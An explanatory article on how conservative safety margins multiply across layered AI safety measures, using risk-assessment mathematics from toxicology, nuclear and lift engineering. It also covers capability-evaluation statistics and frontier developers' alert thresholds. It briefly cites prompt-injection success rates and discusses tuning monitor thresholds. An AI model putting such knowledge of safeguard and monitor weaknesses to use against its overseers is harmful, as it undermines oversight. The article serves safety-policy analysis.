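# How conservative margins compound across layered AI safety measures

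## What a safety margin is and where AI developers add one

A safety margin is the gap someone deliberately leaves between what they estimate or require and the point at which they expect harm. Engineers leave one between the weight a beam will carry and the weight that would break it. Regulators leave one between the dose of a chemical that harmed laboratory animals and the dose they allow in drinking water. Developers of advanced AI models leave margins when they test a model for dangerous abilities, when they set the monitors used to track it after release, and when they decide whether to release it. Decades before AI developers did, chemical regulators and structural engineers faced the question of how such margins combine.

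### A lift and its ropes

The plate inside a lift gives a maximum load, and the ropes could hold several times as much. Engineers usually measure this gap as a ratio or a difference. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define the safety factor as the largest load that does not lead to failure divided by the load the system was designed for. The safety margin, in the strict sense, is the first load minus the second. People also use "margin" loosely for both measures.

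The Code of Federal Regulations' *Helicopters, Hoists, Elevators, and Conveyors* (2022) sets minimum safety factors for the ropes of hoists that carry workers on American building sites. The minimum is 7.60 when the ropes run at 50 feet per minute and rises in steps to 10.70 at 600 feet per minute. If a loaded car puts 1,000 kg on its ropes, they must be able to hold 7,600 kg at 50 feet per minute, which leaves a margin of 6,600 kg.

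That rule also requires other precautions. A drum hoist needs at least two ropes, and a traction hoist at least three. The car needs brakes that can stop and hold it, fully loaded, if it runs too fast. Someone must inspect the hoist at least every three months, and a rope with six broken wires in one turn of its strands must come out of service. Each requirement is sensible and makes the hoist safer, but the rule doesn't give the chance that a car falls with all of them in place, so a reader can't tell from it how safe the hoist is.

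### Median, mean and 95th percentile

The size of a margin depends on where one starts measuring, and an uncertain quantity has more than one possible starting point, such as the median or the mean. The costs of data breaches, for example, are skewed, because most are relatively small and a few are enormous. Suppose the median cost is $1 million, meaning half of breaches cost less, and the 95th percentile is $10 million, meaning 95% cost less. If the costs follow a lognormal distribution (one that turns into a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale), the mean, or average cost per breach, is about $2.7 million.

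| Figure | Cost of one breach | Breaches out of 100 that cost less | A hundred times the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $1 million | 50 | $100 million |
| Mean | $2.7 million | 76 | $270 million |
| 95th percentile | $10 million | 95 | $1 billion |

The mean is well above the median because a few huge breaches make up much of the total cost. The median is the right figure for someone who wants to know what an ordinary breach costs. A company setting aside money for its next hundred breaches needs the mean, because it should expect to spend a hundred times that amount. If it budgeted using the median, it would run out of money well before the hundredth breach, and if it used the 95th percentile, it would set aside nearly four times as much as it should expect to need. A company that must survive one breach with the cash it has on hand should use the 95th percentile or higher. Varshney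 and Alemzadeh use the mean, defining risk as the expected value of the cost.

An estimate is conservative when someone chooses it because it is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. The 95th percentile meets this definition, but the median does not because it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The mean overstates the cost of 76 breaches in 100 in this example, but using it does not add a margin, because people choose it to get the total right.

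Whether a conservative estimate is high or low depends on the quantity. For a rope, it is conservative to estimate the load high and the strength low. For an AI system, being conservative means assuming that attackers are skilled and that monitors catch less than they did in testing.

Even if the mean gets the total right, Varshney and Alemzadeh give two reasons to depart from it. First, people often do not know the distribution. Varshney and Alemzadeh separate risk, where the odds are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where a lack of knowledge leaves the odds themselves in doubt, and they list safety factors and margins among four general strategies that engineers use for safety. Second, an average is reassuring only over many repetitions, and a system that meets just a few cases can do much worse than its average. Both points apply to the worst harms that people fear from AI, which have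 little or no track record from which to estimate a mean. These reasons support making individual estimates conservative, but they do not settle what happens when several conservative estimates go into the same decision.

### Where the margins enter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most of the companies that build them have published safety frameworks, which consist largely of if-then commitments to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a convenient example because it has margins, or room for them, at three points.

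A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers give the model a set of tasks and apply a certain amount of elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the most the model can do, for example by providing tools and extra computing time. They then judge whether the model has reached a danger threshold or is close to one.

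Google adds a margin here with "alert thresholds", which flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer. Google argues for being conservative because other people may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than Google's own testers did. It applies this reasoning less strongly to AI research skills, since it does not expect outsiders to try much harder than Google itself.

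A developer can make a conservative choice without using a number, by treating a risk it cannot rule out as if it were real. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a new model and could not rule out that it might help someone create biological weapons. All three adopted stronger protections as a precaution, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

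A monitor is a rule, classifier or model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while an AI system is in use and decides whether to let each one pass, stop it or flag it for a closer look. A cautious developer adds a margin by setting the monitor's threshold so that it stops doubtful cases as well as clear ones. This lowers the miss rate (the share of harmful cases that get through) and raises the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that the monitor stops).

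A release gate is the point at which a developer uses stated criteria to decide whether to deploy a model, restrict it or hold it back. The decision draws on evaluation results and evidence of how well the safeguards work. Google releases a model externally only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. For a model at a critical capability level, that body also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its setting. The decision-makers can add a margin by asking for stronger evidence than they strictly need or by releasing the model to a small group of users first.

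These three are not the only safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, control over who gets access, and evaluation before deployment. Each measure that stands between a model and a harm is a layer, and a model's layers together form its stack. An evaluation stops nobody by itself, but it counts as a layer because developers use its result to decide how strong the other layers will be, so an error in it affects every layer that follows.

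### Several imperfect layers

Using several imperfect layers of safety measures, so that when one fails another can still prevent the harm, is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infection although none fully prevents it. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which a threat that gets through a hole in one slice hits the solid part of the next.

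AI developers have good reason to want more than one layer of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model input written to get around its safeguards. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the companies' own figures showed that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling. Adding layers assumes that they do not share the same weaknesses. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, notes that duplicating a safeguard is not enough, because layers that rely on the same information can all fail if that information is faulty.

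AI developers have adopted defence in depth quickly. In January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called it helpful for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, but said only that several layers "may be advisable". In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers were adopting the approach. In August 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) described it as the prevailing framework, on the ground that no single safeguard had proved sufficient.

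*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards on deployed models, nine include capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and seven express an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities in testing.

Those counts cover written commitments, and outsiders have had limited means to check how well companies keep them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. So the layers are common, but in some companies it is unclear who is responsible for all of them together.

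### Who chose the total

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks for a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the margin has to allow for a model that improves after its assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off. The paper also finds that developers often leave such margins out, so not every stack of safety measures has a margin at every level.

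Where margins do exist, though, they can easily cover the same doubt more than once. Suppose a testing team worries that its tests did not draw out the model's full capabilities, so it lowers the score at which it raises the alarm. After hearing about this worry, the release committee asks for stronger evidence before approving the model, and the monitoring team tightens its thresholds. Each response is prudent, but the company now has three margins for one uncertainty without anyone having decided that it should.

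In aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable overall frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, that companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, and that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In November 2026, the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in regulation in *Guardrails for growth*, and the first on the list was the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

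Google's governance body is supposed to judge the risk that remains after all the safeguards, and Google wants the effects of its safeguards assessed "holistically". But Google also concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and a judgement that a risk is "acceptable" does not show how much margin was included or at which layer. Ziosi and colleagues found a related gap when companies have to combine different kinds of risk, such as weapons and cyberattacks, into one verdict on a model. The criteria for doing so are often missing or implicit. Combining different risks is not the same as adding up the margins on a single risk, but a company needs a stated overall limit to check either result.

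Two quantities describe what a stack does: the chance that a harmful case gets past every layer, and the amount of harmless use that the stack prevents, either because a monitor stops it or because a gate keeps back the model that people would have used. What values do these quantities take under the margins each team has set, and would anyone who saw those values have chosen them?

Stacked safety margins can go wrong in two ways. The total may be far more cautious than anyone intended, because the separate margins multiply. The stack may also protect less than those margins suggest, because its layers share a weakness and fail together. Both can happen in the same stack, which then turns away many harmless users but lets through an attacker who has found the shared weakness.

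## How conservative estimates multiply

Analysts often estimate a risk by multiplying several quantities. Suppose a model has three safeguards that each independently miss 10% of harmful requests. Then 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three. If an analyst doubles each miss rate to 20% to be cautious, the estimate rises to 0.8%, which is eight times the original because the three doublings multiply.

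*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) gives an example in which a risk is the product of five independent factors. If assessors put each factor at twice its expected value, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). The factors must be independent because otherwise the expected value of the product can differ from the product of the expected values. The paper criticized how American agencies estimated cancer risks, which others defended, but the arithmetic applies to any product of independent factors.

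They also cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which experts allowed only two possible values for each of three factors. The highest and lowest risk estimates differed by a factor of 35,000, so each choice changed the estimate about 33-fold on average. Nobody knew which set of assumptions was best. An assessor who chose the more cautious value every time would have produced the highest estimate.

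### From factors to percentiles

An estimate 32 times the expected risk is plainly high, but percentiles are needed to show how likely the true risk is to be even higher. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) considers a risk that is the product of several independent inputs. If an analyst sets every input at its 95th percentile, the resulting estimate is above the 95th percentile of the risk. How far above depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainty, and the percentile the analyst picked.

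Bogen illustrates this with lognormal inputs, which are inputs whose logarithms follow bell curves. The derivation assumes n independent inputs and, for now, that the logarithm of each has the same standard deviation, σ. Choosing a percentile for an input sets its logarithm z standard deviations above the mean, where z is the normal score for that percentile. For the 95th percentile, z is 1.645.

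1. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms. Each chosen value lies zσ above its own middle, so the total lies nzσ above the middle of the sum.
2. The true sum varies less than that might suggest. Variances of independent quantities add, which gives a variance of nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√n. Some inputs turn out high while others turn out low, and they partly cancel.
3. The score of the estimate is its distance from the middle divided by the standard deviation, nzσ ÷ σ√n, which simplifies to z√n.

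For three inputs at the 95th percentile, the score is 1.645 × √3, or 2.85, which corresponds to the 99.8th percentile. For five, it is 3.68, or the 99.99th percentile, so an analyst who meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of estimating too low has accepted a chance of about 1 in 8,500. Because σ drops out of the formula, the result is the same whether the inputs are well known or barely more than guesses.

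When three inputs each have a 5% chance of exceeding their cautious estimates, the chance that their true product exceeds the product of those estimates is about 1 in 460. Multiplying the three 5% chances gives 1 in 8,000, which is the chance that all three true values exceed their estimates at once. That figure is too low because the true product can also exceed the cautious product if one input is far above its estimate and another is a little below.

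*Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014), a paper on nuclear plant safety, works through an example with two lognormal inputs. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives a failure probability of 14 in a million, which is the 99th percentile of the product, as z√2 predicts. The product's actual 95th percentile is 3.7 in a million.

By the same formula, to reach the 95th percentile of a product of five inputs, an analyst should set each input at a z-score of 1.645 ÷ √5, which is only the 77th percentile. For three inputs, it is the 83rd.

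A method from the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme makes this correction directly. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* applies it to perchloroethylene to estimate a dose that would affect no more than 1 person in 100, with 95% confidence. The estimate depends on two uncertain quantities, whose 95th percentiles are 1.89 and 4.3 times their medians. Multiplying these ratios would give a safety factor of 8.1. The method instead squares their logarithms, adds the squares, takes the square root, as in step 2 of the derivation, and converts back from logarithms, which gives a factor of about 4.9. The resulting dose is 0.08 parts per million, compared with about 0.05 from plain multiplication.

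### How much it matters

An estimate at the 99.99th percentile may be only slightly higher in absolute terms than one at the 95th. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore compares two measures. One is the percentile that the estimate reaches. The other is a ratio, F, which divides the estimate by the value at the intended percentile of the final risk. For equal, independent lognormal inputs, F equals e raised to the power zσ(n − √n), so F, unlike the percentile, depends on σ.

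| Inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile reached | Chance that the truth is higher | F when σ = 0.1 | F when σ = 0.5 | F when σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 99 | 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 1 in 460 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 1 in 8,500 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 94 |

When σ is 0.1, the 95th percentile of an input is 1.2 times its median, and when σ is 1 it is 5.2 times. Five well-measured inputs, with σ at 0.1, produce an estimate 60% above the intended one, which many people would accept. Five poorly known inputs, with σ at 1, produce an estimate 94 times the intended one. Both estimates sit at the same percentile, so anyone who has to pay for precautions in proportion to the estimated risk should care more about F, the size of the overestimate, than about the percentile.

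Cullen also looks beyond simple lognormal products to five simulation analyses from the literature. In these, a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to build a distribution. She finds that conservatism compounds dramatically in some cases and less notably in others.

The effect can be slight when some inputs are much more uncertain than others. When the values of σ differ, the score is z times their sum, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose one input has a σ of 2 and two others have 0.2. Setting all three at the 95th percentile puts the product at about the 97.5th, compared with the 99.8th for equal inputs. The other two add little because the first input accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

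Another reason is that analysts rarely choose cautious values for every input. If one of five equal inputs is set at its 95th percentile and the rest at their medians, the product is at its 77th percentile. Setting two inputs at their 95th percentiles puts the product at its 93rd, and it takes three to push the product past its 95th.

An estimate can contain some very cautious assumptions without being very cautious overall. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) discusses an analysis of the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) risk estimate for a coal-fired power plant. The analysis found that the estimate was only at the 83rd percentile and had about a 1% chance of being too low by more than a factor of 10. The report's *Aggregation* chapter warns against calling a product a "plausible upper bound" when it mixes upper bounds with best estimates,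 particularly if the best estimates are used for the most uncertain inputs.

### When the errors go together

The z√n result depends on the errors being independent. If the same mistake affects several inputs, they will tend to be too low together or too high together, and there will be less cancelling in step 2. When every pair of logarithms has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is σ²(n + n(n − 1)ρ), and the score of the estimate becomes

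zn ÷ √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0 this is z√n again. At ρ = 1 the denominator equals n and the score is just z, so five 95th percentiles multiply to exactly the 95th percentile, with no compounding. In between, five inputs reach the 99.7th percentile when ρ is 0.2 and the 98.3rd when it is 0.5. As n grows, the score rises toward a limit of z ÷ √ρ, so when ρ is 0.5 the estimate cannot pass the 99th percentile, however many steps there are.

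An analyst who multiplies five cautious figures gets the same estimate whatever the correlation ρ is. Correlation widens the range of values the true risk could take, so that estimate is less extreme within the range.

These correlations are between errors in the estimates, not between failures of the layers themselves. If a company tests three monitors on the same set of unrealistically easy attacks, it will overrate all three. Its estimation errors are then correlated, even if the monitors miss completely different attacks once they are in use.

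Analysts seldom know ρ, and defaulting to zero is risky. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) says worst-case analysis is often strongly biased, but that simulation without information about the correlations can be overly optimistic. Similarly, *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* says that averages of many measurements follow a bell curve if random errors dominate, but that systematic errors undermine the usual justification for that curve, and researchers still assume it.

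Toxicologists divide a dose measured in animals by one factor for the difference between species, another for the difference between people, and so on. Suppose each of two factors has less than a 5% chance of being too small. According to *Interpretation of Margins of Exposure for Genotoxic Carcinogens* (2013), a report for the UK Food Standards Agency (FSA), without knowing the factors' distributions or how they are related, we can guarantee only that their product has less than a 10% chance of being too small, which is a weaker guarantee than for either factor alone. The chance could approach 10% only if each factor, when too small, fell short by enough to use up all the slack in the other. This is unlikely in most settings, but the separate 5% limits don't rule it out.

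The FSA report also discusses a 2010 argument by the risk researcher Cooke that people who multiply fixed factors implicitly treat the steps as completely dependent. That would be an odd belief, since people usually split a calculation into steps because the steps seem nearly independent. The report replies that assessors want a dose that is safe enough, not one that hits a target exactly, and that they use round numbers such as 10, so one can't infer such a precise belief from their practice. This seems a fair defence of the assessors, but the product of their factors is still just as cautious if the steps really are independent.

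### Very wide distributions

The comparisons so far have used a percentile. An estimate that is cautious by that measure can be incautious when compared with the mean. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the National Research Council's report, makes this argument in a footnote. One committee member wrote it on behalf of those who wanted the EPA to keep erring on the side of safety.

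The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times e raised to σ²/2, and the 95th percentile is the median times e raised to 1.645σ. Because the first exponent grows with the square of σ, it exceeds the second once σ is above 3.29. A few enormous values then raise the mean above the 95th percentile, so someone who picks the 95th percentile to be careful is using a figure below the mean.

The National Research Council's figures for single lognormal quantities can be used to calculate how conservative estimates multiply. If three inputs with the same ratio of 95th percentile to mean are each set at the 95th percentile, their product exceeds the product of their means by a factor of that ratio cubed.

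| σ | Mean, as a multiple of the median | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Three 95th percentiles multiplied, against the mean of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 5.18 | 31 times higher |
| 2 | 7.39 | 26.8 | 48 times higher |
| 3 | 90 | 139 | 3.7 times higher |
| 4 | 2,981 | 721 | 71 times lower |

In the last row, each extra step makes the estimate less cautious relative to the mean. With five inputs, the estimate is about 1,200 times lower than the mean. It is still at the 99.99th percentile, so it will almost certainly turn out to be too high. The mean is higher only because of the rare cases in which the risk is extremely large.

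According to the footnote, this seriously undermines the complaint that the EPA's caution cascades from step to step. It does so only if the individual inputs are uncertain enough. At σ = 3.29, the 95th percentile of a single input is about 50,000 times its 5th percentile. Nichols and Zeckhauser write that alternative estimates for carcinogens routinely vary by factors of 100 or more. If 100 is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th, σ is only 1.4. Three stacked 95th percentiles are then about 53 times the mean, so the argument requires far more uncertainty than that about each input.

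If the errors are correlated, though, the crossover comes at a much lower σ. For five inputs, it comes when each has a σ of about 1.1 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.66 if they are perfectly correlated. A handful of moderately uncertain inputs that share their errors can therefore behave like one extremely uncertain input. An analyst who multiplies their 95th percentiles may then get an estimate below the mean and be unable to tell from any single figure.

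A lognormal curve has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1. For example, if a risk has a median of one in a million and a σ of 4, its lognormal mean is four times its 95th percentile, but about 70% of that mean comes from impossible values above 1. Counting those values as 1 reduces the mean to 1.6 times the 95th percentile, so the reversal remains but is much smaller.

A more ordinary version of the problem arises well before the crossover. An error of a factor of 100 upwards raises the average far more than an error of a factor of 100 downwards lowers it, though people tend to assume the two balance. The National Research Council points out that a risk of 1 in 100,000, uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, has an average of about 1 in 2,000. The top of that range, 1 in 1,000, is 100 times the central figure but only twice the average, so it overstates the risk much less than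 it seems to. For a summary that is always cautious, the Council suggests the mean of the highest 5% of the distribution, which by definition can't fall below either the 95th percentile or the overall mean.

### When a cautious figure becomes the baseline

A high failure rate is a cautious estimate when the analyst multiplies by it, but dividing by it or subtracting it lowers the result. El-Shanawany shows how this happens in nuclear maintenance, using a hypothetical plant with two independent protective systems. An accident requires both to fail. During maintenance, operators take one out of service and rely on the other.

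| Assumed failure rate of each system | Both in service | One out for maintenance | Rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100-fold |
| Best estimate: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000-fold |

The conservative figures understate by a factor of ten how much maintenance raises the plant's risk. Taking a system offline removes its failure rate from the product, which is the same as dividing by that rate, so a higher assumed failure rate makes the increase in risk look smaller. If maintenance takes 12 hours a year, those hours account for 12% of the year's risk under the conservative model and 58% under the best estimate. If it takes four days, the shares are 53% and 92%.

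The conservative model still overstates the total risk for the year, by a factor of nearly 50 in the 12-hour case. A regulator can therefore safely use it to check whether the plant stays below a limit. It is not a safe basis for a manager's decisions about how long a system can stay out of service or where to spend money on extra protection, because those decisions depend on how the risks compare. El-Shanawany compares being conservative in one area to pushing down a lump in a carpet, which then pops up elsewhere.

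Uplift is the help an AI model gives people beyond what they could manage without it, and testers measure it against a baseline. Suppose 12% of novices complete a dangerous task with the model and 4% complete it with only a search engine, so the uplift is 8 percentage points. A team unsure of the 4% figure might raise it to 8% to be safe, perhaps because another team used 8% to estimate how dangerous novices already are. That cuts the uplift to 4 points and makes the model look half as dangerous, so the cautious choice here is a low baseline.

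Conservative estimates can also distort rankings of risks, since a ranking depends on the ratio of one risk to another. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous. If assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who then restricts B and leaves A alone has increased the risk to the public, even though both estimates were cautious. Had the assessors overstated both risks tenfold, the ranking would have been right. The error comes from uneven caution, which compounding tends to produce because some calculations have more steps than others.

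### Adding upper bounds

Conservative estimates inflate a sum of separate risks much less than they inflate a product. If assessors set five factors at twice their expected values and multiply them, the result is 32 times too high. Adding five separate risks, each set at twice its expected value, gives a total only twice too high, and the same is true for any number of risks. The overstatement in a sum is an average of the individual overstatements, so it cannot exceed the largest.

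The percentile still rises when upper bounds are added. If the errors are independent and follow identical bell curves, a sum of n upper bounds, each with a score of z, has a score of z√n. This matches the result for a product of lognormal inputs, because taking the logarithm of a product turns it into a sum. With five risks at their 95th percentiles, the total is again at the 99.99th percentile.

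Cogliano (1997), in *Plausible Upper Bounds*, separates these two effects. Health agencies often add the upper bounds for several carcinogens to estimate the overall risk. Cogliano calls the total improbable if the true sum has only a remote chance of being that high, and misleading if the true sum is likely to be very different. In his four case studies, the total becomes increasingly improbable as the number of risks grows, but not misleading. He concludes that such sums are useful and that analysts can adjust them downwards to get a more plausible upper bound, or even a central estimate. How well this works depends on the shapes of the distributions and on whether the risks are independent and additive.

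Cogliano's reassurance does not apply when estimates are multiplied. A developer estimating the total harm from a model would add the risks from separate routes, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and multiply the estimates for the steps along each route. Doubling the estimate for each of ten routes doubles the total, while doubling the estimate for each of ten steps along one route multiplies that route's estimate by 1,024.

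## Margins in capability evaluations

Before Google released its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tested whether the model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges from an older set but fully solved none of 13 from a newer set. The laboratory concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google released it with safeguards in place.

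Between the first challenge and a conclusion like that one, a developer can add caution at six points:

1. Testers decide how much effort to put into elicitation.
2. They decide how many attempts the model gets at each task, and whether one success is enough.
3. They choose between the finished model, which refuses dangerous requests, and a version that does not refuse.
4. They turn a handful of results into an estimate, and can take the worrying end of the statistical range.
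5. They set an alert threshold below the level they consider dangerous.
6. They allow for the progress that models will make before the next test.

A developer can use several margins at once. Under a template policy from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a company sets conservative score thresholds because benchmarks are only a rough proxy for danger. The company also works on elicitation to avoid underestimating the model. Both measures are reasonable, but they overlap because a low threshold already compensates for some of the underestimation that better elicitation would fix.

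### More effort, more attempts

The EU's code of practice asks signatories to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches what likely misusers could achieve. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports on their 2025 models with this requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described some mixture of tools, supporting software and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

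It is hard to predict how much a better prompt will raise a score, but easier to calculate the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the institute's comparison, Anthropic reported results from five attempts on written virology tasks, OpenAI from 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests.

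| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in 5 | In 12 | In 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 99.5% |

A model that succeeds once in twenty tries could score from 5% to 92%, depending on how many attempts the testers allow. Scores on real benchmarks usually rise less than this because they mix easy tasks with tasks the model can almost never do, where retrying helps little.

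Whether scoring a model on its best attempt is conservative depends on the attacker. A hacker can tell almost immediately whether a break-in has worked and can easily try again, so scoring the best of 12 attempts is realistic. A novice with five different virology protocols may not know which one is right. The best-of-five score then overstates how much the model helps, which provides a real margin.

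### Taking the refusals out

Refusals lower a model's score without lowering its ability, and attackers often find ways around them. Developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer everything. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported using them in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also used them but did not specify in which tests.

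Testing a helpful-only version of a model, which does not refuse requests, often only prevents refusals from being counted twice, though it may look like an extra layer of caution. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the finished version refuses 90% of requests and so scores 4%. If the people assessing the safeguards multiply that 4% by the 10% of requests that get past the refusals, they get 0.4%, which is ten times too low. Multiplying the helpful-only version's 40% by 10% gives the correct 4%.

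### What ten trials can show

Dangerous-capability tests are often small, because good tasks take experts a long time to write and grade. If a model succeeds in two trials out of ten, the obvious estimate of its success rate is 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate were at the lower end, two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of two or fewer successes at the upper end.

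| Successes in 10 trials | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 2 | 3% | 56% |
| 5 | 19% | 81% |
| 6 | 26% | 88% |

The first row comes from solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, where p is the model's true success rate. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 31%.

Suppose a company has decided that a success rate of 20% is dangerous. It could raise the alarm only when the lower end of the interval is above 20%, or when the score itself is at least 20%, or whenever the upper end is above 20%. With ten trials, these rules give very different results.

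| The company raises the alarm if | Successes needed | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 5% | Chance if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lower end is above 20% | 6 | almost zero | 17% |
| the score is at least 20% | 2 | 9% | 95% |
| the upper end is above 20% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Under the lower-end rule, the company misses a model twice as capable as the danger line five times out of six. Under the upper-end rule, it flags every model, including one with no capability, because even ten failures leave the upper end at 31%. Clearing a model would take 17 failures in a row. All three rules use the same data and the same danger line, so a policy that specifies only the line, and not which end of the interval counts, leaves most of its margin undefined.

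More trials bring the rules closer together. With 100 trials, the company clears a model under the upper-end rule if the model succeeds 11 times or fewer, and raises the alarm under the lower-end rule if it succeeds 29 times or more. The rules disagree only on scores from 12 to 28.

The choice of rule also affects developers' incentive to test. Under the lower-end rule, a developer can avoid alarms by running fewer trials, since a small test can rarely prove that a model is dangerous. The upper-end rule instead requires more trials before a developer can clear a model.

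Acting only when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero is a less demanding rule than it sounds, because the exact lower end is above zero after a single success, regardless of the number of failures. The rule therefore amounts to acting if the model ever succeeds, which becomes more likely as the number of trials grows. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten trials, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

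For Gemini 3 Pro, no successes in 13 challenges would put the upper end of the interval for the success rate at 25%, and 11 successes in 12 would give an interval from 62% to 99.8%. These intervals hold only if the challenges are a random sample of the attacks that matter. Nobody can draw such a sample, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Statistical caution also compounds with the assumed number of attempts. For the model that failed all ten trials, the worst success rate the interval allows is 31%. At that rate, an attacker with five independent attempts would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. A release committee that sees only the 84% cannot tell that it rests on two cautious assumptions and that the model never succeeded in testing.

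### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Google's alert thresholds must give warning before the next full assessment, so the safety buffer has to cover any progress made in the meantime. For example, if the critical level is 60 points on some test, models gain about 4 points a month, and assessments happen every three months, the alert needs to go off at 48 points or lower. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the company can lower the alert to 36 points or test every six weeks.

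Google's current framework, version 3.1, published in April 2026, says that Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress suggests that the buffer is too small. Google may also update a threshold after a model reaches it, so that the buffer "remains appropriate", if it judges that the risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was badly placed, but it also means that the people responding to an alert can change the threshold that triggered it.

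Early safety policies scheduled tests by growth in effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The buffer could then be measured in effective compute. If tests came at every fourfold increase, the alert had to catch any model within a factor of four of the dangerous level.

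Google now runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks for meaningful new abilities or material improvements, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It repeats the full assessment only if it finds such a gain and believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

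This has an advantage over counting compute, because a model can improve much with better tools or a short round of extra training. But "material" has no fixed size, so nobody outside the company can work out how large the buffer needs to be. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement overall but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

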